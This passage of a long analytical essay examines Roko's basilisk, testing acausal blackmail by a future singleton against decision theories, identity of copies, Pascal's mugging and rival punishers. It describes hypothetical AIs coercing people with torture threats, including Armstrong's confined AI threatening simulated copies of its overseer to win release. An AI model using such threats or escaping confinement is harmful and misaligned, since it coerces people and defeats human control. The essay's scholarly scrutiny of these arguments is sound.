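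As with the baron and the countess, the outcome depends on whose policy comes first, and FDT doesn't determine whose does. A donor who faces a singleton that follows CDT may be able to rely on refusal, but she has less reason to fear that singleton. Roko's argument requires a singleton that follows something like TDT, and nobody has shown that refusal works against that kind.

### Two philosophers against refusal

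The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, describes a counterexample in his post *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim knows that he will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat, but Schwarz replies that this victim has already received it, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

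Schwarz concedes that he can't prove this from premises that both sides accept. He also agrees that purely selfish followers of FDT would often do better over a lifetime, since they would receive fewer threats. But among people who have received a threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. A commenter replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse is ever threatened, and if she predicts almost perfectly, such people are threatened so rarely that refusing still does better on average. Schwarz answered that a better test of a theory is how well it does across many decision problems, however they came about.

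Another defender of FDT argued that the man reading the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. To predict him, she has to consider what he would do on reading it, and he can't tell whether he is the real man or the predicted one. If he refuses, he is very probably the predicted one, and his refusal keeps the blackmailer from sending the real letter. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

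In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, he would probably never have been born, so according to FDT he should have them. A follower of CDT stays childless and has a much better life. Roko's singleton would reason much like this man. It would inflict a punishment it regards as bad because, if its decision procedure did otherwise, the donations that helped to create it might never have arrived. Anyone who thinks the man is making a mistake has a reason to think the singleton would be too.

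Schwarz would rather change what an agent wants than how it decides. A victim with enough pride would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit to her, so he can refuse while following causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose a donor would lose 10 by giving and 50 by being punished, but hates giving in to threats so much that doing so would be as bad for her as losing another 45. Giving in is then a loss of 55, so she keeps her money. A singleton that knew this would gain nothing by threatening her, and she can refuse without taking a position on timeless or functional decision theory.

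In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill supports the objection with a case called Bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to choose the right one. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The person is the last one alive in the universe, and nobody will ever predict their actions again.

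FDT tells her to take the left box. If her decision procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, and she would save $100. Taking left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10<sup>26</sup>, because otherwise avoiding a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying isn't worth paying $100. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell people who are certain what each option will bring to choose the one that is best for them.

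He also points out that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they came from. FDT would apparently treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. The same applies to a singleton that used donors' age, income and nationality to guess which of them would give in. A donor's resolution to refuse would not change those facts or the guess based on them, so FDT would give her no reason to resolve to refuse.

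MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the calculators compute different things, but if it has the opposite meaning abroad, they compute the same thing in different notation. He thinks nothing in the machines determines which description is right. Matching a donor's rough idea of a singleton with the real one would be much harder than matching two calculators.

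*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* answers both philosophers by giving up the claim that refusal is rational at the moment of choice. Everyone agrees that a person should bind herself to refuse if she can do it before the blackmailer decides. The essay recommends making one general commitment, as early as possible, to act in every situation as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. She then refuses out of loyalty to her past self. The same commitment requires her to take the box with the bomb, which the essay accepts, though it leaves open whether a real person could go through with it. This doubt matters to anyone who relies on refusal for protection, because a good predictor would know if that person would waver.

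These objections are strongest when the victim has a letter in his hand or a bomb in front of him. Roko's donor has neither, and she doesn't know whether any singleton will threaten her. She is therefore not choosing between certain outcomes, and she might never be blackmailed. She can agree with Schwarz about the one-dollar case and still decide not to pay a blackmailer she has never heard from.

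### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of accepting trades and ignoring blackmail is useful only to someone who can tell them apart. People normally compare a proposal with what would have happened without it. A customer is no worse off for meeting a shopkeeper who wants money for bread, but she is worse off for meeting a man who wants money for not blowing up her car. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on LessWrong, asks what makes this default special, since once the man has made his demand, a world in which he made none is no longer possible. Yet without some default, his leaving the car alone would look like a gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be people's label for proposals they have already judged it best to reject. If so, the advice to ignore blackmail doesn't help them decide which proposals to reject.

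Commenters on the post suggested several tests for telling blackmail from an offer. One was to ask what the other side would do if it believed that the victim could not respond to incentives. A bystander who demands $1,000 to save a drowning child is blackmailing if he would have saved the child anyway, but making an offer if he would have walked on. The commenter who proposed this test noticed that it rewards cruelty, because someone who made himself enjoy blowing up cars would do it by default, and his threats would then count as offers to stop. Another commenter thought the difference was whether the person paying wants to encourage what the money leads to. Paying a shopkeeper gets him to stock more things his customers like, while a blackmailer who is paid will look for more secrets.

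Morality also affects what people treat as the default. When firefighters strike, the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering the public, because they disagree about what each owes the other. One commenter proposed a definition of blackmail that compared only the two sides' preferences. It counted punishing criminals as blackmail, but the commenter wasn't sure that this was a problem.

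By the test about incentives, Roko's singleton is making a threat, because a benevolent singleton would have no reason to hurt donors if none of them could respond. A singleton that reserved the good life for generous donors is harder to classify. It would be making an offer compared with a world in which no singleton ever existed, but a threat compared with what a benevolent singleton would do if donors could not respond, which is to look after everybody. A donor who ignores blackmail but accepts good trades would have to choose between these baselines before she could apply her policy. If the singleton wanted wrongdoers to suffer for its own reasons, refusing would not deter it.

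### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky later described a way to resist without always refusing. In the ultimatum game, two players can share $10 if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then receives slightly less than $5 on average (6 × 5/6 = 5), and so gains nothing by demanding more than $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help either. Yudkowsky's own average falls to about $3.33, which is still more than he would get by rejecting every unfair demand.

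Yudkowsky was writing about commitment races, not about Roko. LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* applies his remarks to the singleton as an example of a "utility function inverter", an agent that pressures others by threatening to bring about what they most want to avoid. In the same passage, Yudkowsky said he would want such agents destroyed but would not threaten them with the same treatment, because nobody should want to live in a world full of utility function inverters.

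For pure extortion the fair payment is zero, so his formula gives an acceptance probability of zero, which again means always refusing. But if carrying out a threat costs the threatener heavily, a small chance of refusal can be enough to deter it. In mechanical blackmail, suppose the victim pays 99.8 per cent of the time. The blackmailer gains $998 on average from payments and loses $2,000 from refusals, so a blackmailer who checks will leave the victim alone. One who doesn't check costs the victim $2,998 on average, compared with $1,000,000 under complete refusal. Partial refusal is therefore better than always paying if about two thirds of blackmailers check, whereas complete refusal requires 99.9 per cent. The weakness is that the blackmailer has to predict the probability itself, precisely enough to tell 99.8 per cent from 99.95.

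A donor would gain much less from refusing only some of the time, because her money is worth 100 to the singleton and it loses only 40 by punishing her. To make the threat unprofitable, she has to give less than 29 per cent of the time. If she gives 25 per cent of the time, the singleton gains an average of 25 from donations and loses 30 from punishing her. Against a singleton that ignores her policy, she loses an average of 40, made up of 2.5 in donations and 37.5 in punishment. Refusing 75 per cent of the time is therefore better than always giving if she is at least 75 per cent sure that the singleton would take her policy into account, compared with 80 per cent for always refusing.

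### What the older theories advise

The donor might reject logical decision theories altogether and use causal decision theory instead. Under that theory, with the earlier figures, she should still give if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent.

The donor can, however, influence that chance by ordinary causal means. In retro-blackmail, the researcher had copied the AI's code before the AI could change, but most of what a singleton might learn about a donor hasn't happened yet. If she refuses openly now, she affects what a later singleton finds out about her. If the singleton would spare people who would never have paid, CDT also gives her a reason to become one of them. CDT and FDT then often lead to the same choice for a donor whose decision isn't tied to anyone else's.

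Followers of evidential decision theory have a reputation for giving in to blackmail, partly because of another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases. An AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly, sends the AI a message asking for $100 million. He sends it only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. Once the message has arrived, paying proves there is no scandal, so an AI that follows evidential decision theory pays. It loses $100 million in 99.6 per cent of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An AI that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million, and paying never prevents a scandal.

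In Roko's case the evidence may favour refusal, because the donor has received no message. Suppose she treats her choice as a sign of how people like her respond to threats. If she gives, she will put the chance that the singleton punishes at 40 per cent, since the threat evidently works. If she keeps her money, she will put it at 10 per cent. Giving costs her 10 and punishment would cost her 50, so keeping the money has an expected cost of 5, and under evidential decision theory she should keep it. Now suppose a causal decision theorist held the same beliefs, was evenly unsure what she would do and thought her choice had no effect on the singleton. She would put the chance of punishment at 25 per cent for both options. Keeping the money would then have an expected cost of 12.5, so she would give.

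## What a donor would have to know, and whom the punishment could reach

A donor who gives out of fear benefits the singleton whether or not it ever punishes anyone. The singleton therefore has a reason to be a real punisher only if donors would give less to a harmless AI that they wrongly expected to punish.

The earlier calculation of gains and losses assumed that nobody would give unless the singleton punished. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of donors would comply if it were a punisher and 29.9 per cent if it weren't, because nearly all of those who comply are reacting to a story they read. If each gift is a gain of 100 and each punishment a loss of 40, being a punisher gains the singleton 0.1 per donor (0.001 × 100) and loses it 28 (0.7 × 40), since 70 per cent don't comply.

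Call the share who comply with a real punisher q<sub>1</sub> and the share who comply with a harmless singleton q<sub>0</sub>. Punishing is worthwhile only if

(q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>)V > (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)C

If q<sub>1</sub> is 30 per cent, the gap has to be more than 28 percentage points, so fewer than 2 per cent of donors could give to a harmless singleton by mistake. The required gap shrinks as more people comply, because fewer are left to punish, and at 90 per cent compliance it is 4 points. In the Alice and Bob model, an accuracy of 58 per cent was enough for Bob only because it implied a gap of about 17 points between what Alice gave a punisher and what she gave a harmless Bob.

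Yudkowsky made a similar objection in the 2014 statement that LessWrong's page reproduces. An AI that hoped to blackmail people would much prefer that they believe the threat without its having to use resources to carry it out. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates in the belief that both will cooperate. Here, defecting means not torturing anyone. To rule out that defection, a donor would need very strong knowledge of the AI, and Yudkowsky thought there was "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed", even if they were trying to get themselves blackmailed. He said there were further obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around the ones he had described, so nobody can assess them and they add little to his case.

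### When punishment is cheap

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a Q&A by the LessWrong user Raemon, asked why the AI wouldn't torture people if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. The answer depends on how much the AI would lose by torturing them. With a gap of 0.1 points, the singleton gains from punishing if it loses less than about 0.14 on each punishment. A benevolent singleton will lose far more because it cares about the victim's pain, while an AI that doesn't care about suffering loses only some computing power.

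*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, posted on LessWrong on 26 April 2026, drops coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and imagines a superintelligence whose goals require it to exist. The post also suggests that this superintelligence could save resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen share of the possible worlds where it exists.

Punishing at random would not help Roko's benevolent singleton much. To reduce its loss from 28 to 0.1 per donor, it could punish no more than one in 280 of those who refuse. A donor who loses 10 by giving would not give to avoid a one-in-280 chance of losing 50. The punishment would have to be 56 times as bad, a loss of 2,800, before giving became as good as refusing. If the singleton's loss rose in proportion, it would again lose 5.6 per donor to gain 0.1. An indifferent AI could make the punishment worse while losing little more.

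Changing the AI's character therefore weakens the objection from knowledge considerably. It also abandons Roko's case against CEV, which depended on a benevolent AI doing something terrible. Even an indifferent AI would have reason to punish only if donors gave more to a punisher than to a bluffer. Otherwise, punishing them wastes computing power, however little it uses.

### Imagining an AI and modelling it

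Donors could provide that gap only if their idea of the singleton depended on what it would actually do. Raemon thinks this would take an enormous mind. "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count", he writes, and he would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to simulate an AI that might blackmail him.

Requiring a donor to simulate the superintelligence may demand too much, because people often predict things they can't simulate. A beginner can't tell which move a strong chess program will play next, but can be fairly sure that it will give up a pawn rather than its queen if it has to lose one of them. Similarly, a donor might predict that a superintelligence will want resources, or will want to have been created, without knowing anything about how it works.

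Such predictions concern what the AI wants, though, and a punisher and a bluffer both want the donor's money. They differ in whether the AI would use resources to carry out a threat that has already succeeded or failed, and the donor can't infer that from its wish for money. Predicting this is more like predicting a particular move in a difficult chess position, where the beginner's rule about queens and pawns doesn't help.

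Agents might also know each other through proofs instead of simulations. Raemon quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who points out that if one civilization simulates another that is simulating it in turn, the simulations never come to an end. A short argument about both of them can. Critch's example is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Write □x for "there is a proof of x". The lemma says that anyone who can prove □(□x → x) → x can also prove x. It takes six steps:

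1. x → (□x → x). This is true in ordinary logic, because if x holds, it holds whatever else is the case.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Adding step 1 to a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of □x → x, so such a proof exists.
6. x. This follows from steps 3 and 5.

Let x be "both agents cooperate". Suppose each agent is programmed to cooperate if it finds a proof that if x is provable, then x is true. Step 3 then holds for them, and the remaining steps show that they cooperate. Neither agent has to run the other's code. Critch uses the idea to suggest how distant civilizations could come to share norms.

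A donor with a proof wouldn't need a planet-sized brain. But step 3 is a claim about what both agents' code does, and two programs can prove it only if each has enough information about the other's code. The donor of 2010 had no code to examine, because nobody had written the singleton. For blackmail, x would have to be something like "she pays, and it would have punished her otherwise". Step 3 would then hold only if she was already someone who pays on finding such a proof and the singleton already punished on finding one. She can't learn from the lemma whether either is true.

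### The "simple core" of the singleton

The April 2026 post argues that a donor can know enough without examining all of a superintelligence's mind, because most of it has no bearing on whether the AI tortures people. The part that does, according to the post, is simple enough for a human to follow. It is the thought that people who foresee punishment will help to create the AI. On this view, anyone who understands this thought has already modelled the part of the AI that matters.

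The author considers the objection that the superintelligence could reason in a "sandbox", a sealed-off part of its mind, conclude there that torture makes sense, and then ignore that conclusion. The human would have modelled the sandbox correctly but would still be wrong about what the AI does. The author replies that under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human concludes and what the AI does. If the AI can rationally discard the conclusion, the human was mistaken to think the reasoning sound.

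That is true, but it doesn't help the argument. A donor who makes this mistake gives just as much as one who doesn't, so a singleton has no need to prevent it. The reply shows only that a donor who reasons correctly can't fall for a bluff, and the objection was that no human knows enough to reason correctly.

The author also cites, as evidence that the threat works, the many people who remain deeply disturbed by it after hearing the counterarguments. But these people are afraid even though nobody has built the singleton, and they would presumably be just as afraid if the eventual AI turned out to be harmless. Their fear raises q<sub>0</sub> along with q<sub>1</sub>, so a singleton has a reason to let them go on worrying and use no resources on punishment.

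LessWrong's readers voted the post down to −8 points. The most useful response came from a commenter who proposed writing a program, at least in outline, for an agent that reasons its way to believing it is the victim of acausal blackmail, so that others could check whether each step was valid. Such a program would also make it easy to test whether the victim's behaviour depends on the blackmailer's. One could change "punish" to "spare" in the blackmailer's code and run the victim again to see whether it still pays. If it does, the blackmailer gains nothing by punishing. If the two were short programs that could read each other's code, the victim's behaviour might well change. Nobody can run this test with a person and an AI that doesn't exist, but nobody has described how changing the AI's code would affect what the person thinks, either.

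### Whether thinking about the threat makes someone a target

Roko believed that people who had thought about the punishment were more likely to suffer it. Yudkowsky's angry reply in 2010 seemed to confirm this. He told Roko that nothing except thinking about such AIs "in sufficient detail" could give them a motive to follow through. But he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

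Thinking about the threat is necessary for responding to it, but it isn't enough to give the singleton a motive. This can be seen by comparing three donors, again with V at 100 and C at 40:

| Donor | Chance of giving to a punisher | Chance of giving to a harmless singleton | Singleton's average gain from being a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never heard of the threat | 0% | 0% | −40 |
| Has read about it and is frightened | 30% | 30% | −28 |
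| Can predict the singleton's policy well | 90% | 10% | +76 |

A policy of punishing benefits the singleton only when the donor can predict that policy. With the frightened donor, the singleton loses 28 on average, because she would have been just as likely to give if it had been harmless. Reading Roko's post could frighten someone who had never heard of the threat, but it could not teach her to predict a superintelligence.

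The frightened donor might still be in danger if the singleton couldn't distinguish her from the good predictor. It would then gain from punishing both if more than about 27 per cent of the people who had thought about the threat were good predictors. If Yudkowsky is right that there are no good predictors, it wouldn't gain from punishing.

A rule that singles out for punishment people who have thought about the threat would encourage people not to think about it. Roko's condition goes further, since it spares anyone who never learned about existential risk. People who took this condition seriously would have a reason to keep their friends from learning about existential risk, and the singleton would lose potential donors.

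Raemon argues that people shouldn't think about acausal extortion if doing so puts them at risk, and that worrying about it is mostly a waste of time if it doesn't. This is sensible advice for someone who hasn't started thinking about it. The April 2026 post is for readers who think they have already gone too far, past what it calls a "logical event horizon", and who can't protect themselves by deciding to forget. It concludes that a rational person in this position would try to speed up AI progress.

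But thinking about the threat doesn't put a donor in the last row of the table. She must be able to tell a punisher from a bluffer and be disposed to pay the punisher. Months of worry won't teach her to tell them apart, and she can still decide whether she would pay. Personal guilt also matters less than it sounds, given how the post describes the AI. In one version, the AI scans the internet for people who contemplated and defied it. In the others, it simulates roughly average human minds thinking the same thoughts, or whole classes of people and even aliens who might have had them. A reader who closed the page after one paragraph would resemble those average minds about as closely as one who had worried for a year.

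### Living donors and copies of dead ones

If the singleton appeared while the donor was still alive, it could punish her directly. Bank and tax records would show roughly what she earned and gave. The singleton would find it harder to establish that she had known about existential risk, as Roko's condition requires, but it could search her messages or question her.

If the donor had died, the superintelligence would need to make a copy of her to punish. The human brain contains about a hundred trillion connections between nerve cells. Recording a single bit about each would take about 12.5 terabytes, and a faithful copy would surely need more. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for fifty years would leave about 18 million words, or roughly 100 megabytes of text, about a hundred thousand times less. Recordings of her voice and face would add to this, and the superintelligence could fill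 in whatever her brain had in common with everyone else's. It could not recover a memory that she never mentioned and that left no other trace, unless someone had preserved her brain.

How closely the copy resembled her would depend on the records. It would also have to be capable of suffering. Many philosophers think a computer could be conscious if it carried out the right processes, but others, such as John Searle, have denied this. If Searle was right, a copy running on a computer would only behave as if it were in pain, and the singleton would have to build a living body.

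### Why the donor should care about a copy

If the singleton can make a copy of the donor that suffers, the threat influences her only if she cares about that suffering when she decides what to do with her money. She might care because she believes the copy would be her. On psychological accounts of personal identity, a person survives as long as someone later has her memories and character, connected to her in the right way. On bodily accounts, she ends with her body or brain, and the copy is someone else who falsely remembers living her life.

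Even the psychological account has a problem when there is more than one copy. If the singleton makes two, they are different people, since one can suffer while the other sleeps. They can't both be identical to the donor, because they would then be identical to each other. Some philosophers conclude that identity isn't what matters, and that a person has reason to care about every future being with the right psychological connection to her. It is unclear how strong that connection would be in a copy pieced together from old emails.

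A donor who doesn't think the copy is her might still pity it. If she cares a tenth as much about the copy's pain as about her own, the punishment counts as a loss of 5 to her instead of 50. That is less than the 10 she would lose by giving, so she keeps her money. She has to care at least a fifth as much for the threat to work, even if she is certain that the singleton would carry it out. But if compassion moves her, the victim needn't be a copy of her. The singleton could threaten to hurt her grandchildren or a stranger, and wouldn't have to reconstruct her.

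One commenter on the April 2026 post asked whether it could ever be rational to punish a copy of someone from the past because the original had imagined that such a copy might exist. This would be especially hard for a benevolent singleton to justify. To punish a dead donor, it would have to create a new person to make her suffer, whereas a living donor would already exist.

### The donor who might already be a copy

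Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment of February 2010 gives the donor a more selfish reason to care. An AI that its builders have confined to a computer tells a man called Dave, by text, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him. It will put them all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and inflict what will feel like a thousand years of torture on any that also refuse. Then it asks how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

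If there are a million copies of Dave and one original, and Dave can't tell which he is, he might put the chance that he is the original at one in 1,000,001. Adam Elga defended this kind of reasoning in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in an impregnable battle station, learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him in the same state of mind and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and so ought to surrender, though Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

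Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objected that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who bets on a fair coin faces a risk because she knows the odds, whereas Dr. Evil has no odds to go on and only lacks evidence about which of the two he is. If he called this a 50 per cent chance, he would be claiming knowledge he doesn't have. Weatherson added that such principles tend to lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If he is right, Dave can't calculate his chance of being a copy by counting, though this doesn't show that the chance is small.

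Even if Elga's principle is correct, it helps Roko's argument less than it helps Armstrong's AI. It is a rule for dividing belief when people are confident that duplicates exist, and a donor who has received no message isn't confident of that. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a singleton is running a million copies of her, and applies Elga's principle only within that 1 per cent. Her chance of being a copy is then just under 1 per cent, and a billion copies would barely raise it. Her expected loss is 0.5 if she keeps her money and 10 if she gives it away. Her chance of being a copy would be much higher under ways of reasoning that give more weight to worlds with more observers.

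Dave can't rule out being a copy on the grounds that the AI couldn't have learned enough about him from a short conversation by text. If he is a copy, he has only the memories the AI gave him, and can't compare them with those of the man outside. The same point makes it easier to threaten a dead donor, because the singleton wouldn't need her letters if it could invent a donor and let her believe she was living in 2010.

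Several people who discussed Armstrong's scenario said they would refuse and shut the AI down. Another suggested that Dave promise that if he ever helps build a friendly superintelligence, it will create more copies of him in this situation than the confined AI can, and reward the ones who refuse. If the confined AI can run a million copies and the friendly one later runs a billion, then by Elga's reasoning a Dave who refuses is about a thousand times more likely to be rewarded than tortured. The plan works only if he keeps the promise and does not dread torture a thousand times more than he values the reward.

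Armstrong's AI also has an advantage over Roko's singleton because the real Dave has yet to decide. The AI already exists, can talk to him, and gains its freedom if he gives in. By the time Roko's singleton can run a copy of a donor, the real donor has already given her money or kept it, and the copy can give away only simulated money. The copy could tell the singleton exactly how the donor reasoned. But the singleton needed the donor herself to know in 2010 what it would do, and making a copy later cannot add to what she knew then.

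## Small probabilities and rival superintelligences

A donor may doubt every premise of Roko's argument and still feel that it is too risky to ignore. Losing the money matters little compared with endless torture, so perhaps even a tiny chance of punishment is a reason to give. Roko reasoned this way when he said that a one-in-a-billion chance could be worth acting on with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake.

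The argument requires six conditions: somebody builds a singleton of the right kind, and the premises about motive, the link between decisions, commitment, compliance and knowledge all hold. If each condition has a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is one in a million. RationalWiki's editors add that every further condition makes the story more convincing but less probable. But a defender can accept any such figure and imagine a worse punishment. With a one in a million chance of punishment, giving and keeping the money are equally good if being punished is a million times as bad as giving, and giving is clearly better if it is a billion times as bad.

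### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal made a similar argument for believing in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the four cases. If God exists, a believer gains eternal bliss and an unbeliever suffers eternal fire. If God doesn't exist, the believer has wasted some hours on prayer and the unbeliever has kept that time. An infinite gain multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so the wager favours belief however unlikely God is to exist. The essay's first objection is that many religions promise bliss to their own followers and punishment to everyone else.

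The basilisk differs from Pascal's wager in several ways. Roko's donor has to give up all her disposable income, which is more than Pascal asked for, and her punishment might be finite. A frightened donor's money would be as useful to a singleton as a sincere donor's, whereas Pascal's unbeliever has to find a way to believe. More importantly, a believer can't affect whether God exists, but a singleton will exist only if people build it, so a donor who pays for the work out of fear makes her punisher more likely to exist.

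*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, rejects the comparison with Pascal because Roko was arguing against building such an AI. But the comparison still fits donors who take the threat as a reason to give.

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a more troubling variant of the wager, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. Each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

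Under a common way of assigning probabilities, a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. A hypothesis that takes n bits to describe starts with a probability of about 2<sup>−n</sup>. Adding another arrow to the number of victims takes only a few bits, so it may cut the probability to a hundredth of what it was while making the number incomprehensibly larger. Anyone who multiplies the probability by the number of victims will therefore hand over the five dollars.

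In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon and offers Pascal a reward instead. The mugger raises the reward until Pascal, who maximizes expected value, gives up his wallet. The argument uses no infinite quantities, so objecting to infinities won't help Pascal.

Roko's donor has even less evidence than the mugger's victim, who has at least heard someone claim to have the powers. Nobody has threatened the donor, and she decides for herself how terrible the punishment might be.

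### The calculation with two punishers

An objection like the one about rival religions applies here, since a different superintelligence might punish people who gave. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the donor will face a singleton that punishes her for keeping her money, and p<sub>2</sub> the chance that she will face one that punishes her for giving it. Let H be the harm of the punishment, and let giving cost her 1.

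| | Singleton punishes non-donors | Singleton punishes donors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives | −1 | −1 − H | −1 |
| She keeps the money | −H | 0 | 0 |

Her expected loss is 1 + p<sub>2</sub>H if she gives and p<sub>1</sub>H if she doesn't. Giving is therefore better if

(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)H > 1

In an example where p<sub>1</sub> is 1/500, a figure from Roko, and H is 1,000,000, giving spares her an expected harm of 2,000 at a cost of 1 if p<sub>2</sub> is zero. If p<sub>2</sub> is also 1/500, giving spares her nothing. If p<sub>2</sub> is smaller than p<sub>1</sub> by 0.00001, giving still spares her 10. She has a reason to give as long as p<sub>2</sub> is smaller than p<sub>1</sub> by more than one in a million, which is 0.05 per cent of p<sub>1</sub>. If H were ten times larger, a tenth of that difference would be enough.

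A few months after his post, Roko wrote in a comment, which RationalWiki reproduces, that he wished he had never come across these ideas. He said they had given him the tools to do himself great potential harm, even when "premultiplied by a small probability", and he suggested "1/500 type numbers" for that probability. He probably meant the chance that the harm would reach him. He did not offer the figure as the chance of a punishing singleton. The chance of harm is close to p<sub>1</sub>, but it could include other dangers, since his post had also discussed deals with unfriendly AIs on other quantum branches.

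He didn't explain how he got the number. With the six conditions above, he would have to be about 35 per cent confident of each, given the ones before it. That is generous, considering how little anyone knows about a singleton's policy. RationalWiki's editors also warn that the probabilities people give to remote possibilities tend to add up to more than 1. There can be at most one singleton, so a person who gave a probability of 1/500 to each of a thousand rival stories about its character would assign them a total probability of 2.

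### Whether the rivals cancel out

According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky remarked in the original discussion that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko's. In 2020, Roko agreed that this kind of objection works, saying that the basilisk had the same "many gods" problem as Pascal's wager.

Fiction offers examples. In Roth's *Roko's Wager* (2022), a basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped to create it, because they brought it into a "world of boredom and pain". In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills all but five people and torments the survivors. These stories show that p<sub>2</sub> isn't zero, but the donor needs a reason to think p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are almost exactly equal before concluding that they cancel.

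RationalWiki's editors argue that a person who has read about one speculative AI, out of an astronomical number of possible ones, has learned practically nothing about the motives of future AIs and has no reason to consider one punisher much more likely than another. This supports making both probabilities small. But not knowing which probability is larger doesn't show that they agree to within 0.05 per cent. Weatherson's objection to Dr. Evil, that Dr. Evil would be turning a lack of evidence into precise odds, applies here too.

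The threats might also balance because rival AIs would have opposite motives. Roko's singleton wants donations because they make its own existence more likely. The same donations reduce the chance that an AI that only wants paperclips will exist, so by Roko's reasoning that AI should punish people who gave to the friendly project. An AI that regretted existing would have a similar motive to punish whoever paid for it.

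The two cases aren't exactly symmetrical, though. The paperclip AI wouldn't mind its victims' pain, so it would be far less reluctant to punish them than a benevolent singleton would. That is a reason to make p<sub>2</sub> larger than p<sub>1</sub>. But an AI that hated existing could switch itself off, which is a reason to make p<sub>2</sub> smaller. The paperclip AI might also punish people for failing to fund its own builders, and a donor can't give all her income to both projects.

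RationalWiki also suggests that the singleton might itself fear punishment. It could never rule out that a more powerful AI was simulating it to find out whether it would torture people. If it took this possibility seriously, it might spare them, which would lower p<sub>1</sub>. But the more powerful AI might just as well want the singleton to carry out its threats, so the singleton would face the same problem as the donor.

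None of these considerations produces a near-exact balance, and they leave the donor unsure which punisher is more likely. Suppose she thinks the gap between p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.00001 in one direction or the other, with a 51 per cent chance that it favours giving. The average gap is then 0.0000002 in favour of giving, which multiplied by 1,000,000 is 0.2. That is less than the cost of 1, so her uncertainty is enough for her to keep her money, even without an exact balance. But if she imagines a punishment ten times worse, the product becomes 2 and she should give. As long as she lets H grow without limit, even the slightest lean in either direction will eventually determine whether she should give.

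### Paying for the punisher

The formula also treats p<sub>1</sub> as fixed, although gifts to the people building the singleton would increase it. In December 2010 a reader objected to funding the Singularity Institute for this reason, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Best career models for doing research?*. The reader would rather have the universe turned into paperclips than support the Institute if doing so risked endless torture. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, the Institute had no plans that would make anyone more likely to be tortured. The reader conceded that the Institute wouldn't hurt anyone deliberately, but thought it might accept harm to a few people to stop a paperclip AI.

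The harm to other people could outweigh the protection a donor gains. Suppose her gift raises the probability of a punishing singleton by one in 100,000, and the singleton would punish a thousand other people. The gift spares her an expected harm of 2,000 but exposes them to an additional expected harm of 10,000 in total (0.00001 × 1,000 × 1,000,000). One person's gift would rarely have so much influence, and if it did, it might also help to prevent human extinction. But if a donor assumes that her gift makes the singleton more likely, she also has to count the harm the singleton would do to everyone else.

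### General answers to such gambles

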